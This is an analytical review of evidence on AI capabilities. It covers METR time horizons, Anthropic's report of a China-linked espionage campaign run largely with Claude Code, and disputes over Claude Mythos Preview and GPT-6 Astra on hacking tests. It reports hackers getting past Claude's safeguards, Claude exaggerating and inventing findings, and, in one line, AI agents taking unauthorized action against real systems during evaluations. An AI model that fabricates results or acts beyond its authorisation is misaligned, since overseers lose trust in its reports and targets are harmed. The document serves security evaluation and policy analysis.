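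Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem. An extra hour of human time does not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Much of the growth between GPT-4, at about four minutes, and OpenAI's o1, which Lee puts at 40 minutes, falls within this range and may represent a fairly small gain in ability. Later growth falls outside the range, so it can't be discounted for the same reason.

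*How to game the METR plot* makes the more radical criticism that the steady exponential line follows almost automatically from the type of curve METR fits, because each additional long task a model solves multiplies its horizon. This is partly right, since a steady rise in the share of tasks solved will look like exponential growth if task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. But the share did not have to rise steadily. As Nguyen and Fithian note, METR's fit never uses the models' release dates, so the line would have gone flat if new models had stopped solving harder tasks.

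In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not come by November, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

### Clean tasks and messy work

A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. They are self-contained and clearly described, and a computer can score them. Companies can train their models on tasks like these, which may make the models better at such tasks than at other work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on several measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that it may not have accelerated as much on work whose results are harder to check.

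METR agrees with much of this. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), lists ways people overinterpret the result. Horizons are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR would need roughly 300 varied tasks of each length to measure a 99% horizon.

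METR's human times also come from people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. A programmer who has known the code for years would be much quicker. This helps explain why METR's early 2025 trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use Claude 3.7 Sonnet and similar tools, even though the model had a horizon of about an hour.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam's ratios imply time horizons of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. A projection of METR's chart gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure.

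Those ratios are probably too large. When Naam compared the companies' models with projections for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The 26.7-hour figure is also a reconstruction from other benchmark scores, and METR later measured only 27 hours at the easier 50% standard. Naam also discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible to complete as written. If more than one in five are like that, even a perfect model cannot succeed on 80% of requests. Still, it is hard to explain all of a 33-fold gap this way, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

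*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of the index.

In November, METR responded mainly by testing judgment directly. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

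METR described evaluation designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, though a design could presumably be competent without being one METR would want to run. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic of rapid AI progress, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

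The time horizon could still be accurate for the work it measures, despite these results. A model can succeed half the time at well-specified programming tasks that take a person 27 hours and still be poor at deciding which program is worth writing. Both abilities probably matter for the danger that concerns METR most, AI that does AI research without people. Forecasts based only on the software horizon would therefore tend to put that capability too early.

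Longer tasks will be even harder to measure. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few good programmers could spare a month. Cotra also doubts that very long tasks differ in kind from shorter ones. A bug that takes an hour to fix is hard to split between people, but a team can usually divide a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks each. If agents could do the same, a model with an 80-hour horizon might make steady progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because even well-organised projects benefit when everyone understands the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

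Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on tasks without checkable answers to remain hard to establish. An alternative is to study the research itself, as METR did that month in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) based the AI Futures Project's new forecasts mainly on METR's assessment.

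## The 2025 report of an espionage campaign run largely by AI

People find out what AI agents can do through evaluations, but also when a company catches someone misusing one. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on companies and governments. The company believed this was the first documented case of a large cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

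Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company noticed the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

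Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company at first wrongly reported the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of activity, and described it in one place as a share of the tactical work and in another as a share of the campaign. In one of the company's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The person accounted for about 3% or 4% of the time spent on that job. Anthropic attributes 10% to 20% of the effort to people, so it apparently wasn't measuring effort by time.

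Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a more useful estimate in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. But people first had to build the software that directed Claude, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. The announcement's phrase "without substantial human intervention" therefore applies to running the attack but not to preparing it.

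### What the critics doubted

Many security professionals criticised the report, mainly because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that government agencies had recently published such traces for other Chinese espionage. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a hacking specialist known as djnn objected that outsiders could verify very little of the report.

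Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. According to Information Age's *World's first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI*, he also tried to replicate the attack and ran into a bug. Like a failed test, this is weak evidence, because the hackers had presumably spent much longer getting their system to work.

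Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models until they disappeared. Meta had a stake too, because it had released its own models openly. Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic did stand to gain, since its report recommended using AI for defence and praised Claude's usefulness for it. But the report was also embarrassing, because Claude had done the hacking and its safeguards had not prevented it. Anthropic had also notified the victims and the authorities, who could have contradicted it. The commercial motive is therefore a better reason to distrust the report's wording than to doubt that the campaign happened.

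The attribution to China also drew questions. The Grugq, a well-known researcher, asked why Chinese hackers needed an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, would have expected them to build something in-house, and guessed that they wanted to be seen. Klein replied that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of China's security ministry. The group had also worked office hours and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein withheld some of the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the case is.

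### Ability or novelty

Few of these critics denied that AI could do this kind of work. The claims did not surprise Murray, who thought many hacking tasks were similar enough to programming that Claude Code should manage them. Jeremy Kirk, a cyber analyst, accepted that AI would let attackers work on a larger scale but wanted to hear from one of the 30 targets. Critics' doubts about AI's ability were mostly about its reliability. Murray was wary of the suggestion that the hackers had made Claude Code more reliable than it is for everyone else, and thought its fabrications might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

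Anthropic's main claim was that AI had replaced skilled labour, which would matter even if none of the techniques were new. The complaint about familiar tools doesn't address that claim, and Anthropic had itself reported that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on standard tools.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but noted that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which "could have been done with standard tooling". Hackers have long used programs that scan networks or guess passwords for hours unattended. If Claude spent much of its time starting such programs and reading their output, part of the 80% to 90% may be work that no person would have done by hand anyway.

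### Anthropic's answers and the missing confirmation

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators of compromise with technology firms, research labs and other partners, but did not want to make them public. On 17 December Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath to Congress (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He repeated the report's caveats about invented results and human operators, and conceded that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques.

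Graham's testimony was also more careful than the November report about who could repeat the attack. The report had warned that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now potentially do so. Graham testified that the case showed models helping "dedicated, sophisticated groups", and the evidence supports no broader claim. Anthropic had better evidence about amateurs from an earlier case. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes how a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. People directed that operation much more closely than the espionage campaign, however.

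No victim or government appears to have publicly confirmed the details of the GTG-1002 campaign. SC Media wrote that such a claim usually comes with evidence such as technical indicators, statements from victims and governments, and analysis by independent researchers, but that the absence of this evidence did not make the claim false. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity published technical evidence that a China-linked group was using language models, and OpenAI reported that attackers had used its models to help write basic malware. Both reports make it more plausible that China-linked hackers would use AI, but The Stack's account of them contains nothing like AI doing 80% of a campaign.

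Later writers often treated Anthropic's account as established. *Toward Risk Thresholds* states the 80% to 90% figure as fact, and *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that the case "settled a question that had been theoretical until then". Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, describes about 30 targets in the United States, although Graham had testified that the targets belonged to foreign governments and global companies. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) was more careful. Its letter asking Anthropic to testify attributed the facts to the company's report, and its press release called the operation "partially autonomous", which is closer to Klein's description than Anthropic's announcement is. All of these documents rely on one company's investigation, so together they are no stronger evidence than the original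 report.

### What formal tests showed in the same months

The day after Graham testified, AISI published its Frontier AI Trends Report, which covered models released up to October 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation". The best models completed an average of 50% of hacking tasks at apprentice level (one to three years' experience), up from under 9% in late 2023. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience.

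The models were much worse at attacks with several stages. AISI published results for the first three of nine stages in one of its cyber ranges. Models increasingly completed the easiest but rarely completed the other two, even though AISI tested each stage separately. Anyone who read only this result might have concluded that the campaign Anthropic reported was impossible.

But AISI was testing whether a model could manage without help, whereas GTG-1002 had people checking the work, and a few minutes of human attention at the right moments can make up for a lot of unreliability. As a made-up example, suppose an attack has five stages and a model succeeds at each one 60% of the time. On its own, it completes the whole attack about 8% of the time ($0.6^5$). If a person spots each failure and lets the model try that stage once more, its chance of passing each stage rises to 84% and its chance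 of completing the attack to 42% ($0.84^5$). Real second attempts would help less, because models tend to repeat their mistakes and defenders may notice the first attempt.

The campaign did not need a high success rate either. A system with a 10% chance against each of 30 targets would get into three of them on average, which is roughly the handful Anthropic reported.

The hackers had also put a lot of work into elicitation by building their own software around Claude. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the original needed. AISI acknowledged that it did not always do this work and that it might be underestimating what attackers could do with the models. It had also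 found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, so it is unsurprising that a well-funded group got around Claude's.

The tests therefore made a campaign like this one plausible, if people supervised it and accepted many failures. They did not support the idea that a model could have run it alone, and Anthropic did not claim that in its detailed account. AISI doesn't name the models in its results, so nobody can look up how the version of Claude that the hackers used performed.

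One test came closer to real conditions. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent and ten professional security testers searched a live network for flaws. The agent did better than nine of the ten, and 82% of the flaws it reported were valid. However, the agent had permission to search the network and did not have to steal anything or stay hidden.

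### How an incident differs from a test as evidence

AISI usually gave each model ten attempts at a task and counted the failures, and it can give the next model the same task. Anthropic observed only one campaign. It didn't know how many other groups had tried something similar with another company's model or had used Claude without being caught, so a handful of successes out of 30 is not a general success rate for AI hacking. Easterly's question about standard tools also has no answer, because nobody can rerun the campaign without Claude.

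On the other hand, an incident includes much that tests leave out. The GTG-1002 campaign had real targets, and its operators had strong reasons to get the most out of the model and correct its errors. If Anthropic's account is accurate, real organisations lost data, so the campaign is also direct evidence about outcomes.

Readers have to take both kinds of evidence partly on trust. AISI withholds the details of its riskiest tasks, and Anthropic withheld its indicators from the public. But AISI has no model to sell, and it published its general methods and their limitations.

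A lack of incident reports is poor evidence that AI can't do something. The public hears of an incident only if someone tries the attack and someone else notices that AI was involved and decides to publish. Anthropic could investigate this case because the hackers used its servers. If they had run an open model on their own computers, as Saade would have expected, no AI company would have had records of it. AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so hackers could probably have run a similar campaign with an open model by the middle of 2026.

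### What later evidence settled

Later tests left little doubt that AI could do this kind of work. Anthropic had reported in November that abilities were doubling in six months on its own tests. In December, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. That is nearly sixfold growth a year, compared with less than threefold at the eight-month rate. The new estimate covers the months of the campaign, so the December report had probably understated how fast models were improving at the time.

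Newer models then exceeded both trends, and one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, became the first to complete an entire AISI cyber range. AI agents also took unauthorized action against real systems during evaluations in 2026 (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026).

None of this proves what an older version of Claude did in September 2025. A better check would be to give that version a good scaffold and a human supervisor and have it attack a simulated network, but nobody appears to have published such a test. If Anthropic's account is right, AI could do most of the work of a supervised espionage campaign by mid-September 2025. Anthropic is still the only source for the exact share of the work and the link to the Chinese state. *Countering misuse of AI*, a September 2026 report, covers dozens of groups but also comes from Anthropic.

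## Claude Mythos Preview and the dispute over its hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it said was too good at hacking to release to the public. Anthropic had been the only source of information about the 2025 espionage campaign, but outsiders could use this model and check many of the company's statements about it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, on a line of code that automated tests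 had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. According to Anthropic, it did nearly all of this without human steering.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could fix flaws in their software before similar models became common. Anthropic described only flaws that the maintainers had already patched. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, which lets anyone confirm later that the document existed when the hash was published.

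The announcement covered two skills, finding flaws and exploiting them, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against confusing them. Exploiting a flaw is often much harder than finding it. An attacker needs both skills, but most of the critics' evidence was about finding flaws.

### Schneier and the charge of publicity

Security technologist Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points, according to Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype*. Refusing to release the model had brought Anthropic wide coverage, and he noted that OpenAI soon had an equally frightening unreleased model. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar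 model for a small group of companies.

Schneier thought AI was already superhumanly good at finding, exploiting and patching flaws. He thought a "sea change" in attacks might have just happened, might have happened six months earlier, or might be six months away, so he disagreed with Anthropic mainly about whether this model marked the change. He also thought defenders still had the advantage, because AI was better at finding and fixing flaws than at turning them into working attacks. Within weeks, researchers had results that counted against this view.

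Anthropic benefited from the publicity, and it planned to charge its partners for the model once their credits ran out. But the flaws it described were real, since the maintainers had patched them. Whether the model was a "leap" depends on what earlier models could already do.

### AISLE's small models

AISLE, a startup that runs a competing system for finding flaws, tested this. It isolated the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. In AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One had only 3.6 billion active parameters (the internal numbers a model uses for each token) and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model identified the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. The models' rankings changed so much from task to task that AISLE concluded there was no single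 best model for security.

Schneier relied on these results, but the test was much easier than what Mythos Preview had done. Project Naptime had shown in 2024 that a poor set-up can hide a model's ability. AISLE's set-up instead exaggerated the models' ability, because AISLE had already cut out the right code and so removed most of the searching. In the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared this with telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. By that commenter's count, the models reported a flaw in all 18 cases that had one, but also in 12 of the 18 that did not.

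That error rate would be a severe problem in a real search. Suppose one of a thousand pieces of code contains a serious flaw. A model that flags every flawed piece and two-thirds of the sound ones would find the flaw, but someone would have to pick it out from 666 false alarms.

AISLE answered part of this objection with a simple scanner that searches a whole codebase without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, even when it used a model with 3.6 billion active parameters. The scanner also found new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, AISLE's chief scientist, Fort, counted three publicly recorded FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle.

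These are small numbers from an interested party, and AISLE already knew about the showcased flaw when it built the scanner. The new bugs are better evidence, because nobody had pointed them out beforehand. Together the results make it hard to argue that only Mythos Preview could have found flaws like these. They don't show that a small model could have built the exploits, the ability that had worried Anthropic most.

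### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's code and sent him the report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one and rated it low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had.

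Curl was a hard test for a new tool because programmers had tested and audited it for years, and other AI tools had led to more than 200 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. A better tool can find fewer bugs than its predecessors if programmers have already fixed the easy ones.

Epoch AI took the curl result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found. Later discoveries make that doubtful. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the scan found 18 more vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. In the autumn, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced another batch, including one of high severity, a rating the project had given only twice since 2021. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

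Programmers may have introduced some of these after the scan, but not the one that was 25 years old. So there was plenty left to find in May, and a single scan missed it. More scans or better instructions might have found much of it, so the result is weak evidence of the limits of Mythos Preview's ability. But it is a reason not to expect one run of the model to find everything.

Anthropic's own later service did not find anything dramatic in curl either. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes an automated report of 5 November that claimed 45 vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so that following its advice would have created the flaw. Nine in ten reports therefore identified a real problem, but only one in nine identified a vulnerability. (The project had recently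 become stricter about what counts as one, and Anthropic does not seem to disclose which model the service uses.)

### AISI's tests and the apparent tie with GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute published its own results in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025.

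These challenges test skills one at a time, so AISI also used The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which an attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress when it reached that limit.

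Three successes in ten attempts prove that the model can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network was also an easy target, because it had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that many companies use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. On Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an industrial site, the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never completed the attack.

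Soon afterwards AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the two models looked about equal. The news site gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert challenges, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. AISI had first reported 73% for Mythos Preview, and the 4.4-point difference between its two scores is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the models. Some people now argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, since OpenAI had released an equally capable model and no catastrophe had followed.

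But there were two versions of Mythos Preview. AISI's first results came from an early checkpoint, while Anthropic's partners had received a stronger one on 7 April. AISI later tested the stronger one, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. Combining these accounts with Epoch AI's gives the following picture:

| Model | Expert challenges | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
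|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 73%, later given as 68.6% | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, version given to partners | not reported | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The critics had compared the two models correctly, but they had used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic was withholding. AISI's results on its two ranges suggest that the difference between the versions mattered, but can't establish it on their own. If two models were equally good, chance would still give a particular one of them a lead as large as six successes to three nearly one time in five.

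### Harder tests of exploitation

The other reason for the apparent tie was that many tests had become too easy. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can crash programs using known flaws, Anthropic reported 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic later raised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, which removes nearly half the gap. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym was essentially saturated anyway, partly because its instructions don't make clear that the model must use one particular flaw.

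Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) admit in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that when they announced Claude Mythos Preview, no public test of exploitation was hard enough to measure it. They had relied on demonstrations instead. By 22 May, two harder tests existed.

ExploitBench, built by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for the flaw. It then tries to gain up to 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code, and programs check each one. This shows how far a failed attempt got, which a pass-or-fail score would not.

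All the models could trigger the flaws. Over six attempts at each of the 41 flaws, Mythos Preview managed to run code of its choice with 21 of them. No other model using the same scaffold did so for any flaw, though one using a private scaffold did so for two. Schneier had described AI as better at finding flaws than at turning them into attacks, which still fits the other models' results but fits Mythos Preview's much less well.

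ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, Linux and other programs. Given two hours per flaw and with the usual security protections switched off, Mythos Preview built a working exploit for 157, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Including exploits that used a different flaw from the intended one, the totals are 226 and 36. On a third test, which uses 12 recent flaws in programs that manage cryptocurrency, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money. That was about 75% more than the next model took, a much smaller lead than the tenfold gap on ExploitGym.

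These numbers are not fully independent of Anthropic, which ran its own models, helped to create the cryptocurrency test and contributed researchers to ExploitGym. People from OpenAI and Google also contributed to ExploitGym. Each model in ExploitGym used software recommended by its developer, which could explain part of any gap between companies. ExploitBench is the cleanest comparison because all the models ran in the same set-up and its creators verified Anthropic's results. Bias in the set-up seems unlikely to explain a score of 21 to zero.

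### Epoch AI's cyber index

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one scale, using a modified version of the method behind its general Capabilities Index. In the general method, a model's score on a test depends on how far its ability exceeds the test's difficulty:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of test $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply the score rises with ability. Fitting all of these together lets researchers compare models that took different tests.

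The formula also shows how a saturated test can hide a large difference between models. If two models' abilities are two units apart and $\alpha_b$ is 1, they score 95% and 99% on a test whose difficulty is three units below the weaker model's ability, which looks like a tie. On a test with difficulty halfway between their abilities, they score 27% and 73%. Real tests often contain a few faulty questions that nobody can answer correctly, and these can erase even the four-point gap.

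Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the results since early 2025 and estimated how long ordinary progress would have taken to match each new model. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, as the critics had said.

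If the central estimate is right, a model with this ability would otherwise have appeared around November 2026. That seven-month jump is substantial, though it may seem modest if "leap" is taken to mean a complete break with the past. The intervals for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 overlap, so the index alone does not put Mythos Preview clearly ahead. The ExploitBench results are stronger evidence that it is ahead.

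Much of the estimated jump comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's cryptocurrency test. Anyone who distrusts Anthropic's part in these tests has reason to trust the index a little less. But Epoch AI left out the model's three successes on Cooling Tower because AISI had not published the average number of steps, and including them would probably have widened the model's lead. Epoch AI also had to estimate what share of ExploitGym's flaws anyone could exploit fully. The test's creators estimated 60% to 70%, and the index barely changed for any assumption of 50% or more.

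### The weaker case for finding flaws

Nearly all the tests in the index measure exploitation. The best models had already saturated every test that Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code, so it used public records to count the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded each month. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just when Mythos Preview became available.

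The amount of searching had changed as well as the model, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme called Daybreak. If companies had spent as much on running older models over the same code, they might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE's results make this more plausible. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run an old model and a new one on the same code with the same budget.

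Reports from Anthropic's partners were mostly favourable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model did not find any new type of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that AI had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but the company was also using OpenAI's models. None of these reports measures how much Mythos Preview added to what earlier models could do.

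The model's advantage in finding flaws may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms. A model that can build a working exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Cloudflare, another partner, noticed that few of the model's reports were false. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. A security team with a thousand possible flaws and time to examine fifty would benefit a great deal from a model that helps it decide what to fix first, even if an older model could have produced the same list.

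On the evidence available by June, Anthropic was right about exploiting flaws and may have been right about finding them. Its critics had good evidence that older models could find many of the same flaws, but several treated this as refuting the company's whole claim.

### Zero Energy

The tests that separated Mythos Preview from its rivals did not stay useful for long. In September OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, so the perfect score meant that the old test had become too easy, not that the model could exploit any flaw. Its 42.4% on ExploitGym is harder to interpret. If only about 65% of the flaws in that test allow a full exploit, the model had already exploited roughly two-thirds of the ones it could.

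Security professionals had noticed the problem earlier. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late 2025 David Slater, whose company uses AI attacks to test defences, had dismissed public hacking tests as "useless". His AI agents had beaten every one within four weeks.

Restricting access also gained less time than Anthropic expected. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available in six to twelve months. About four months later, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users, though with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests.

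AISI had meanwhile spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no route planted for the attacker to find, so a model had to discover one that AISI did not know about.

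AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, after an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though more time or better prompts might have helped it.

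The success rate is also striking, because a model that succeeds less than 78% of the time would complete 12 runs out of 12 less than once in 20 such tests. In April, the best result on a much easier network had been three runs out of ten. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took a little over five hours. AISI spent five months building the network, so it makes little sense to compare the two times, as some news coverage did.

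Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". AISI had underestimated AI capabilities all year, repeatedly revising its forecasts upwards, and did so again here.

AISI believes the result supports OpenAI's decision in November to rate GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking, because the models devised new attacks on a hardened network when given only a goal. However, evaluators do not all mean the same thing by "hardened". The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model evaded detection 52% of the time, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

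Zero Energy could not test evasion properly because it had automated protection on its computers but no security team watching for an intruder and responding. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. The network was smaller than most companies' and used no cloud services, so there was less to attack but also less to search through. AISI tested the models with their hacking safeguards disabled, so an ordinary user would get much less help. But a larger budget or a skilled human operator might have produced a stronger attack.

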